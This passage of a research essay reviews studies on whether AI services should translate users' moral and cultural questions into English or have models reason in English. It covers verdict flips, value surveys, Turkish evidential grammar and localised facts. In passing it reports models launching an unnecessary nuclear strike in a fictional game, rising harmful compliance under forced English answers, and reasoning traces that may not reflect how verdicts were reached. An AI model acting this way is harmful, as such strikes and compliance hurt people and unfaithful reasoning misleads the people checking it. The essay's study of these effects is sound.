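| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
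| Magistral Medium | 7.8 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 13.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 8.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

Reasoning in English narrowed the gap between languages for all nine models on the Chinese dilemmas, but for only six on the forum dilemmas. GLM 4.6 condemned 35% of narrators when everything was in English and 41% when everything was in Chinese. When it was told to reason in English about the Chinese stories, it condemned 49%, which is further from the all-English rate.

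The forum figures need some caution. The rates for individual models imply average effects of about 11 points for the reasoning language and 7 for the story language, but the published averages are only 7.16 and 3.46. Grok 4's figures are particularly hard to reconcile with each other. Changing its reasoning language on English stories moved its condemnation rate by 19 points, yet only 12% of its verdicts reportedly flipped. On a fixed set of dilemmas, the rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that flip. Li and colleagues excluded invalid replies, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas fit the published averages better.

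The improvement in individual verdicts is much smaller. When the story language and the reasoning language both changed, the nine models flipped an average of 21.0% of their verdicts on the forum dilemmas and 18.2% on the Chinese ones. When only the story language changed, they flipped 18.3% and 16.1%. Li and colleagues do not specify which reasoning language they held fixed in the second case, so those figures only approximate the effect of always reasoning in English. If the approximation holds, fixing the reasoning language would prevent about one flip in eight.

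When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned in English about the Chinese dilemmas, its condemnation rates differed by only half a percentage point between story languages, but changing the story language alone flipped about 17% of its verdicts.

### Why individual verdicts still flip

Some flips may come from differences between the original and translated stories. The translators had instructions to write naturally and adapt cultural references where appropriate, so in one story YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. In another, a sister-in-law who lives at home became a woman of around sixty who "lies flat" there, Chinese slang for opting out of effort. Reasoning in English doesn't remove these differences, because the model is still judging the Chinese version of the story.

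Many of the remaining flips probably involve borderline dilemmas. On the forum dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 flipped 13.3% of its verdicts when only the story language changed and 13.3% when only the reasoning language changed. If the two changes had affected different dilemmas, changing both languages would have flipped nearly 27%, but it flipped only 15.6%. They must largely affect the same dilemmas, and some verdicts probably flip once and then flip back. Even with a fixed reasoning language, these verdicts can still flip when the story language changes, and some might also flip if the story were reworded in English.

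The language of the question can also influence the answer after the reasoning is complete. Zhao and colleagues swapped reasoning traces between languages and had models answer immediately. Accuracy depended on the language of the question even when the traces were identical. The study used factual and maths questions, but a model might also reach different verdicts on the same moral dilemma posed in English and Chinese, even after identical English reasoning.

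Similar reasoning doesn't guarantee the same verdict either. Li and colleagues compared pairs of reasoning traces, one in English and one in Chinese, about the same story written in the same language. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar traces. When the final explanations were also among the most similar, the figure fell to 2.9%. That drop is less informative, because a model that reaches the opposite verdict will naturally explain it differently.

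A simpler alternative is to let the model answer in Chinese but tell it to apply the same moral standards as in English. In a trial with 30 dilemmas, this reduced flips by 27% in Ernie, 12% in Qwen and 33% in Claude, though for Qwen and Claude that is a difference of about one dilemma each.

### Consistency in a fictional nuclear crisis

Reasoning in English can also make answers more consistent by making one of them worse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in a ten-round strategy game against its rival, Beta. The first nine rounds were scripted, and the model chose Alpha's last move. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy Beta and win the game immediately. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

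In the main scenario, Alpha was already so far ahead that it would win without launching. Touchent tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with English and Japanese prompts and told it to reason in one language or the other, with 30 runs of each combination. The model launched at these rates:

| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

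The gap between English and Japanese fell from 86 points (93% versus 7%) when the model reasoned in the language of the prompt to 13 points (93% versus 80%) when it reasoned in English for both. With only 30 runs per combination, the 95% interval for the smaller gap runs from about −4 to 30 points, so the two rates might be equal or still differ substantially.

Consistency improved only because the launch rate for the Japanese prompt rose from 7% to 80%, while the answer to the English prompt didn't change. Reasoning in Japanese for both prompts would also have narrowed the gap, though only to 30 points, and the model would have launched far less often. If launching an unnecessary nuclear strike is wrong, English reasoning produced more consistent but worse answers.

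The instruction to reason in a particular language also affected these rates. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones, so the gap was 40 points rather than 86. Telling the model to analyse the situation in English more than doubled its launch rate, even though the prompt was already in English. An ordinary service without this instruction might see a much smaller change.

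The model's written reasoning suggests a possible explanation. Without the instruction, 80% of the Japanese replies and 43% of the English ones mentioned moral or human costs. Among the English replies, 1 of the 13 that mentioned these costs recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that didn't. But the answer format required the model to give its move before its reasoning, so it may have used the moral language to justify a decision it had already made.

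Touchent tested the effect of reasoning language in only one model and one scenario. In the wider experiment, which varied only the language of the prompt, some models launched almost every time in every language, so changing the reasoning language would probably have made little difference in those models. English prompts also didn't always produce the most launches. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. If its reasoning language had the same effect as the prompt language, reasoning in English would make it launch more often for Japanese users and less often for French ones.

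A similar risk exists with harmful requests. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring answers in English raised harmful compliance from about 69% to 82% in one category of Punjabi requests.

### The foreign-language effect in people

People's moral judgements can also depend on the language they use. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people using a foreign language were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. They attribute this to a weaker emotional response in the foreign language, which lets people give more weight to the consequences.

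*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) later found the effect in the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death, but not in the standard trolley dilemma. Emotions were weaker in the foreign language in both dilemmas, but this did not explain the change in judgement. The researchers suggest instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms less accessible. A meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, found a significant effect only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and even there it was very small.

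Li and colleagues see a parallel with models, which generally gave more lenient verdicts when they reasoned in Chinese. But Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek, all developed in China, also became more lenient in Chinese, which is hardly a foreign language to them. Being more willing to sacrifice one person to save five is also different from being more lenient towards the narrator of a family dispute.

The analogy is even less useful for predicting the effect of an English pivot. English is a foreign language for many users, but it is usually the language the model was trained on most. A model that reasons in English for a Japanese user is therefore not like a Japanese person reasoning in English.

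### Training models to reason morally in the user's language

Developers can also train models to reason about moral questions in the user's language, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did with small open models in *MET*. The model first chooses the considerations most relevant to a dilemma from a list of 37, such as duties, harm to those affected or the authority of institutions. It then uses these to reason in that language.

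To train the second step, the researchers needed moral questions with answers they could check. They generated dilemmas together with characters whose values determine the right answer, which can be yes, no or ambiguous. When the model's own reasoning reached that answer, they trained the model on that reasoning. The tests have the same form. In one, a fire chief has taken for himself some wood from trees that off-duty firefighters cut down. The model must decide whether punishing him is acceptable to someone who values ethical public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, and the correct answer is "ambiguous".

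Before training, forcing Qwen 3 4B to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.17 points on a scale of 100. After training, it reasoned mostly in the user's language without being forced to, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model did when free to reason in English. Forcing the language after training raised this advantage to 2.02 points. The exceptions were Hindi, where the original model still did best when left to choose its reasoning language, and Chinese, where it already reasoned in Chinese.

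Most of the improvement seems to come from the training rather than the list of considerations. The original model scored 58.8 with the list. The trained model scored 61.4 without it and 62.8 with it.

These results weaken the argument that models need English to reason well about moral questions, but they don't show that native-language reasoning is as consistent as reasoning in English. Lee and colleagues adapted the dilemmas to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company, so the tests can't measure whether the same dilemma gets the same verdict in every language. Their method also encourages the model to choose different considerations in different languages. Because the model has to judge from a character's point of view, a high score shows that it can apply someone else's values but doesn't show that its own are stable.

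### English explanations of questions in other languages

Lee and colleagues want models to reason in the user's language partly so that users can check the reasoning. Checking it only helps if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. An explanation can convince a reader without being faithful.

An English explanation of a question in another language may be especially prone to this problem. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that such explanations may read fluently but be less faithful to cues in the original text. Suppose one Chinese phrase in the paternity-test story makes the parents sound protective and leads the model to support them. A fluent English explanation could cite financial responsibility and never mention that phrase. The study measures faithfulness with two standard tests. One checks whether the model's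 prediction weakens when researchers remove the words the explanation treats as important, and the other checks whether those words alone are enough to produce the prediction.

Reasoning in English may also have less influence on the answer. Zhao and colleagues shortened reasoning traces or added errors to them and checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the traces more in other languages than in English, and less in larger models than in smaller ones. If that also holds for moral dilemmas, an English trace may be a poorer guide to the verdict than one in the user's language.

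The evidence on faithfulness in English is mixed. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) took models' stated verdicts on whether maths problems could be solved and compared them with a separate estimate based on the models' internal states. In Gemma and Qwen models, the two matched less often in English than in languages with less training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, they matched most often in English. The question and answer were in the same language, so the study doesn't directly test English explanations of foreign-language questions. But it suggests that faithfulness in English has to be checked for each model.

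## Whose norms does English bring with it?

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what a user planning to join a protest against new labour laws should tell a sister who thought it was dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese, it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, for example by suggesting lawful petitions. If a service translated the question into English first, a Chinese user would lose that warning without knowing it.

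The main objection to an English pivot is that it replaces the differences between languages with whatever values the model expresses in English, and nobody tells the user. Pre-translation replaces them completely, while English reasoning replaces them only partly because the language of the question still affects the verdict.

How far this moves an answer from local opinion depends on two distances. If *E* is the model's answer in English, *N* its answer in the user's language and *H* the average opinion in the user's country, the pivot adds

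|*E* − *H*| − |*N* − *H*|

Suppose people in a country rate divorce 4 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable it is, and the model rates it 8 in English and 7 in the local language. Routing through English puts the model 4 points from local opinion, but it would be 3 points away without the routing, so the routing adds only 1 point. Comparing the model's English answers with a national survey measures the 4-point gap but not the 3-point gap.

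The values a model expresses in English have at least three possible sources. The first is English text. If a model learned liberal views on divorce from English web pages and conservative ones from Arabic pages, routing an Arabic question through English would replace the conservative views with the liberal ones. The second is post-training. If a developer trains a model to oppose discrimination and the training carries over to Arabic, Arabic speakers will get much the same answer with or without the routing. The third is the set of concepts that English makes easy to express. A translator who turns an Arabic moral term into "fair" adds an English idea to the question before the model receives it, which can't happen if the model reads the Arabic.

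### Claude's answers and those of 90 countries

The World Values Survey asks people around the world the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, took 55 of its questions on which countries disagree most, asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times in English, and compared the answers with the national averages of 90 countries. Claude gave at least two usable answers to 47 of the questions, and on 31 of those its position lay outside the range of all the national averages.

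| Question (ten-point scale) | Claude | Lowest and highest national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 10 | 1.12, 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? | 1 | 1.67, 7.18 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? | 1 | 1.23, 6.01 |
| Income equality | 2 | 4.37, 9.37 |

Being "beyond" every country is less extreme than it sounds. A national average can reach 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10, so the many people who answer 10 on homosexuality are also beyond every country. Claude's overall pattern of answers, which is more informative, correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those for Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, so Claude's values in English are closer to northern European opinion than to American.

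Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and then added a sentence naming the user's country, for each of 12 countries. The advice implied the same position as before in three quarters of the cases where a comparison was possible. When the position did change, it moved towards local opinion 60% of the time. Claude left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies. Another copy of Claude judged the replies, though its ratings agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 40.

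Pourdavood suspects that Claude's answers fall at the end of the scale because of its constitution, a written set of principles that Anthropic uses in training. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response has no natural stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently will end up there. But Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without the constitution to compare. Removing the system prompt made Claude refuse more questions but barely changed the answers it gave, which rules out only the prompt as the cause.

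Claude's constitution doesn't seem necessary to produce an individualist lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models' advice to users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a career that the user's parents oppose. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual). On average, the advice was more individualist than survey answers from the user's country, by 0.89 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.92 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, yet GPT-5.4 leaned just as far as Claude. The exact size of these gaps means little, because the survey questions only loosely match the dilemmas. For example, the study compared advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

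### American values in Chinese models

If the values came only from American developers, models from Chinese companies should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item moral questionnaire. They compared the models' answers with survey answers from about 2,800 Chinese and 2,400 American people, and questionnaire answers from about 500 people of each nationality.

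All 20 models answered both more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Much of the gap came from a few questions. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

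The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because it doesn't separate the two populations well. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' answers still leaned towards the Americans' much more than the average Chinese answers did.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, since the companies don't publish their training data. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Post-training could also matter. Developers in both countries train their models to be harmless, and the models, like Americans, gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and avoiding harm. Chinese respondents rated those statements only about average.

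### Do answers in the local language fit better?

If models already express the same values in every language, routing them through English would change little. Piper put 15 professionally translated questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in six languages. Apart from a few cases like the protest, the answers were strikingly similar and mostly liberal. When a parent who disapproved of homosexuality asked what to say to a gay son, ChatGPT recommended openness and support in every language.

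Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English in its chat window before replying in another language, and suggests this could explain the similarity. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answers without writing a reasoning trace.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a larger comparison, can be used to estimate what routing through English would change. It covers ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with each language matched to one country. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and the national averages on 23 of those questions. In the first two columns, the prompt told the model only to answer as a human. In the third, it also specified the culture.

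| Country | English prompt | Local-language prompt | English prompt naming the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Pre-translation would replace the correlations in the second column with those in the first. Across these seven countries and the Netherlands, Russia and Turkey, the average correlation would fall from 0.44 to 0.35. The drop is largest in India, Turkey and Egypt, where the models' English answers are almost uncorrelated with local opinion. In Germany and Russia, the English answers match local opinion slightly better than the German and Russian ones do.

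But even without a pivot, the answers in Chinese and Arabic matched American opinion more closely than local opinion. The Chinese answers had a correlation of 0.38 with Chinese opinion and 0.78 with American opinion, and the Arabic answers had a correlation of 0.26 with Egyptian opinion and 0.69 with American opinion. Most of the distance from local opinion that critics attribute to the pivot is therefore present without it.

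Haslett and colleagues found the same imbalance. On the survey questions, matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only 0.04, while the gap between Americans and Chinese people was 0.30.

A model that is better at a language doesn't necessarily match its speakers' opinions better. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had three Gemma models and three older OpenAI models generate responses for imaginary survey participants in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, then compared the share who favoured each position with the real share. For the Gemma models, the match improved with language skill in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, it improved with skill only in English, while it got worse in Dutch and showed no clear trend in Danish or Portuguese.

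Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is used mainly in one country. Answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if models take their values from text in the language of the prompt, and American opinion if the values come from post-training in English. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three of the six were closer to American opinion, and in Portuguese, none were closer to American opinion than to that of Portuguese speakers. Neither text in the prompt's language nor post-training in English explains all three results on its own.

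In the Middle East and North Africa, the local language made the fit worse. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on 864 survey questions for 16 countries. They scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − national average| / length of the scale

Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.050 on average, or about half a point on a ten-point question. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. The researchers can't tell whether the models understood the cultures less well in these languages or simply understood the languages less well.

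This seems to contradict the gains for Egypt, Iran and Turkey in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The results may differ because Zahraei and colleagues also named a nationality in two of their three kinds of prompt. The prompt's language gives the model some useful information when it is the only clue to where the user lives. Once the prompt names the country, the language adds little information, and the model still has to work in a language it handles less well. *LLMs and Cultural Values* fits this explanation, since prompts that named the culture worked better in English than in the local language.

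This isn't a firm rule, though. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models predicted how people in 16 named societies would rate everyday behaviour. Prompting in the local language brought the predictions 0.02 to 0.11 scale points closer to the survey results. Jeripity Venkata found that the direction of the language effect depends on the model. With the country already stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's.

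A pivot would therefore widen the gap between Claude and local opinion in most of those countries, but only by about a sixth. It would change nothing for Nigerian users, because Jeripity Venkata's Nigerian prompts were already in English. Yet the advice for Nigeria was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey, the widest gap for any country.

Some of these small language effects may not be real. Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested a dozen models and found that changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model about as far on a standard map of cultural values as actual countries are from each other. The large lean towards Western opinion remained throughout these checks, but the precise position of each model was not stable.

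On this evidence, routing through English imposes English norms less than critics suppose, at least on average. But an average can hide a change that matters a great deal to one user, such as the missing warning about the protest. The averages also did not predict the result of the nuclear-crisis game, in which reasoning in English made Claude far more likely to launch. The objection is strongest for users in countries like India, Egypt and Turkey, whose languages do carry a weak local signal that translation would remove.

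### Naming the country instead

A service that uses a pivot could try to restore this signal by adding the user's country to the English text. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, this worked better than using the local language in most of the countries in the table. The paper also measures whether a model's answers to a question vary across countries in the same way as people's answers. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.44 with an English prompt naming the culture, and 0.38 with both together. A plain pivot would show no such correlation, since it gives every country the same answer.

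Zahraei and colleagues found a similar advantage for English in telling countries apart. When they asked models about 14 Arabic-speaking countries by name, the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. Routing through English would therefore preserve more of the variation between these countries than prompting in Arabic does.

But a country's name can also call up a stereotype. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that a country label may move a model towards what people there think or towards what others say about them, and that it is hard to tell which from the answers. With Japan, models may be repeating what others say. In Jeripity Venkata's study of ten countries, Japan's survey answers were the most individualist, but all three models gave Japanese users advice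 that was more group-oriented than those answers. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, one model that was asked to answer as a Russian began several answers with "Comrade".

Naming the country also doesn't work equally well in every model. It hardly affected the substance of Claude Sonnet 4's advice in Pourdavood's test, while Jeripity Venkata found a clear effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different dilemmas and scoring, so the newer model isn't necessarily more responsive.

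### Are English moral words neutral?

Survey comparisons provide little evidence about the influence of English concepts, because researchers typically write a question in English and translate it into other languages. People and models in every country therefore respond to the same imported idea. A pivot through English works in the opposite direction, since someone describes a problem in their own moral vocabulary and the system has to find English words for it.

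The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *Imprisoned in English* (2014) that scholars who write in English tend to treat words such as "fair" as names for something all humans recognise, when these words are products of one culture's history. Many languages have no exact equivalent of "fair", and German borrowed the word. The Polish word *sprawiedliwy* overlaps with it but is often closer to "just". A researcher who asks whether Polish villagers consider an inheritance "fair" has already decided which distinctions matter, and may mistake an English category for a fact about human morality.

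Wierzbicka's remedy is to describe moral ideas using about 65 simple meanings, such as "good", "bad", "want", "do" and "people", which she and her colleagues believe every language can express. A rough account of "unfair" might be that when people do things together, they can't do some things to one another, and everyone would say it is bad if someone did one of these things. Someone whose language has no word for "fair" can understand this, and an English speaker can learn the Polish idea in the same way.

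The remedy limits what the argument can prove. If a few plain sentences can explain "fair" in any language, then its meaning can be translated, though not by a single word. Wierzbicka's case doesn't depend on the stronger idea that people can't grasp a concept their language has no word for, which Piper and most linguists consider false. English speakers can also draw finer distinctions when they need them. An earlier version of the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used had a single category for fairness. The current version separates equality, where everyone gets the same, from proportionality, where people get what they have earned.

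Still, needing more words is a problem for a pivot, because translation systems generally aim for a natural sentence of similar length and don't explain moral terms. Suppose a Polish user says that a brother's larger share of an inheritance is not *sprawiedliwy*, and the translator writes "not fair". The model may then focus on whether the shares are equal, when the user was asking whether the brother deserved more. The user sees only the Polish reply, so neither side has a chance to correct the misunderstanding.

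Extra words don't guarantee a faithful translation either. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives an example from the World Values Survey, whose English version asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The official German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one to sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A person could easily accept an unmarried couple living together and still object to frequent changes of partner. Each translator had to decide what "casual" meant, and that decision changed the moral question.

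A pivot could reduce the problem by keeping the user's original term next to the English one, with a short explanation. Researchers could easily test whether this matters by giving a model two English versions of the same dilemmas, one with the nearest single word and one with the explanation. They could then compare the number of verdicts that change between the versions with the number that change under ordinary rewording.

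## What knowledge and meaning are lost on the way through English?

Even a translation without mistakes leaves some things out. Turkish verbs, for example, can mark whether the speaker witnessed an event, which English verbs can't do. People also rarely mention what they expect a listener to know already, such as which country they live in. The original question gives a model some clues to this missing information that the English version may lack.

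### One Turkish sentence

Suppose a user asks in Turkish whether to hire a friend's cousin, and says of the cousin: *Patronuna vurmuş.*

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *patron* | boss |
| *-un-* | his or her (or "your") |
| *-a* | marks the boss as the one who was hit |
| *vur-* | hit |
| *-muş* | past tense, for something the speaker did not witness |

A full translation of the Turkish would be "Apparently he or she hit his or her boss". It could also mean "your boss", but context normally rules that out. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the translator has to guess "he" or "she", or write "they", which could suggest several people. If the model judges a man who hits someone more harshly than a woman who does, the guess could change its advice.

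The ending *-muş* matters more. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) translates it as "apparently" or "reportedly", since speakers use it for hearsay and inferences. The other past form, *vurdu*, usually presents the event as something the speaker saw or is sure of. English can express the difference with an extra word, but its grammar doesn't require one, and "hit" is a natural translation of both forms. A model that reads "She hit her boss" may advise against hiring her, when the better advice is to find out whether it happened.

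The choice of ending also depends on how much speakers trust their source. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The information was second-hand in both cases. Among answers that used one of the two endings, 32% used the indirect one after trusted sources and 48% after less trusted ones.

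However, a pivot can only lose information that the model would otherwise have used, and the ten models in the same study followed this pattern poorly. Gemma 3 27B showed it most clearly, using the indirect ending in 1.5% of its answers after trusted sources and 11.1% after less trusted ones. Another model shifted in the wrong direction. All ten were fairly small, and a model may understand an ending that it seldom writes, so the leading models could well lose more in translation than these.

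Terms of address cause a similar problem. The University of Chicago's *Turkish-English Vocabulary* defines *teyze* as a maternal aunt and as a title of respect for an older woman. The "lady next door" in the experiment is a *teyze* in the Turkish sentence. "Lady" is good English, but it leaves out her age and most of the respect, while "aunt" would make her a relative. If a user asks whether to report a noisy *teyze* to the landlord, translating the word as "aunt" would turn a dispute between neighbours into a dispute within a family.

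Reasoning in English avoids some of this, because the model still has the Turkish text. But if its trace begins by restating the problem as "she hit her boss", the later steps may build on that. With pre-translation, the translator could add a note that the person's gender is unknown and that the user is repeating hearsay. The translator can get this information from the Turkish sentence, but often the missing information isn't in the source sentence.

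### The language as a clue to the country

The right answer to "What is the emergency number?" is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain. Asking in Spanish at least narrows down the possible countries, but translating the question into English removes that clue.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured how well models use this clue. Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions about matters such as laws, dates and measurements, translated into 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 countries or regions. None of the questions names a place. The researchers gave them to 32 models and calculated a bias towards the United States for the 11 languages other than English:

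US bias = share of replies containing the US answer − share expected from coincidence

The second term is needed because countries can share an answer. A model asked in Indonesian for the drinking age is right to answer 21, which is the limit in both Indonesia and the United States. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence.

Many of these replies were partly right. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer but unnecessarily added the US one. In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one, such as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one. In another 8.7%, the model favoured an answer that fits the United States but only some of the countries where people speak the language, such as 911 for a question in Spanish.

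Training models to follow instructions increased the US bias in every model family compared. It also made models list more answers per question, often by adding the American one.

The language of a question is a poor clue to the user's country when that country is one of the smaller ones. In Spanish, answers for Spain and Mexico appeared more often than their share of the correct answers would suggest, while those for Bolivia and Honduras appeared less often. In French, answers for France crowded out those for Haiti and Mali. A Haitian user would therefore lose less than a French user from a pivot through English, because the model often omits Haiti's answers even when the question is in French.

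In LocQA's results for English, the United States was also over-represented, at the expense of Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. LocQA does not test translated questions, but these results suggest that translating through English would produce the same answer to a question about emergency numbers in every language, probably one that includes 911, and that this answer would be wrong for most of the world.

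### Stating the country

Adding the user's country to the English text, the repair discussed earlier for survey answers, may also work for local facts. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* shows why. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap, and for a Turkish user they would calculate it as

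gap = *P*(local answer | English question with "I live in Turkey") − *P*(local answer | Turkish question alone)

This is also a comparison between a repaired pivot and no pivot. The researchers tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali on questions about names, cities and customs. Each question had one American and one local answer. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B.

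On this test, English with the country stated was much better than the user's own language without the country. But the format made the task easy, because a model given Turkey as the user's country only has to reject the American option. In Gemma 2 9B, stating the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on questions about cities. On a set of human-written cultural questions, the share rose only from 75% to 86%.

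Putting a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, currency, city or cultural object, also narrowed the gap greatly. Translators can therefore preserve some context by leaving such words alone. Converting lira into dollars, or replacing a Turkish dish with a familiar American one, removes a clue that the model could have used.

Stating the user's country had two drawbacks. The researchers had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived, and measured how similar the versions were. On a scale where 1 means identical, stating the country raised average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B. The rise in GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was too small to distinguish from chance. A model acting as judge also rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotypical. If advice changes in the same way,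 users in Turkey would get answers that are more uniform and more stereotypically Turkish.

The researchers reduced both drawbacks by steering the model's hidden states towards the local culture instead of stating the country. In Turkish, the similarity of Gemma 2 9B's stories was 0.434 with the country stated, 0.411 with steering and 0.396 with neither. The judge also found the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. But on questions about names, the model chose the local answer 91% of the time with the country stated, 72–75% with steering and 61% with neither. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and nobody from the cultures concerned judged the stories.

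### Dilemmas that leave the context open

A moral judgment may depend less on the country than on how its institutions work. Paying an official a little extra for a permit is plainly corrupt where permits are easy to get honestly, but easier to excuse where the office issues none without a bribe. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models' assumptions about how institutions work vary by language.

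Six models rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 5, in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. Fifteen stories came in two versions, one stating that an institution had failed and the other leaving this open. Nine other stories involved private matters and no institutions, such as deceiving a friend. For each story, Powdthavee measured how much the average rating varied across the nine languages.

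The ratings differed more between languages than they did for the private stories when the context was open (*p* = 0.007), but not significantly more when the failure was stated (*p* = 0.14). Powdthavee interprets this to mean that models absorb assumptions about institutions from the texts in each language, but an explicit mention of corruption triggers a uniform response learned in post-training.

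The evidence for a collapse is weaker than it sounds. The main planned test compared the open and explicit versions directly, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). The open stories also had only one translated version per language, while the others had two, so averaging may have removed more translation noise from the others. The link to real institutions is uncertain too. Differences between languages barely tracked differences in the quality of government (a correlation of 0.16), and the correlation rose to 0.52 only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the data.

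If the pattern is real, a pivot does the most harm to short questions. Suppose a Bengali speaker asks only whether it is acceptable to pay "something extra" for a permit. A model may answer the Bengali as if honest applicants wait for years, but answer the English translation as if the permit office works properly. If the user explains that the office ignores everyone who doesn't pay, the answer depends less on the language of the question, so less is lost in the pivot.

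The service can't easily supply that explanation. It may have data showing that the user is in Bangladesh, but not whether this office takes bribes. Adding that officials there are corrupt would insert a stereotype into the user's question, and the user would never see it. Asking the user would be safer. Some models already decline to answer when they lack context. In the localisation study, GPT-4o did so for 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt didn't say where the user lived.

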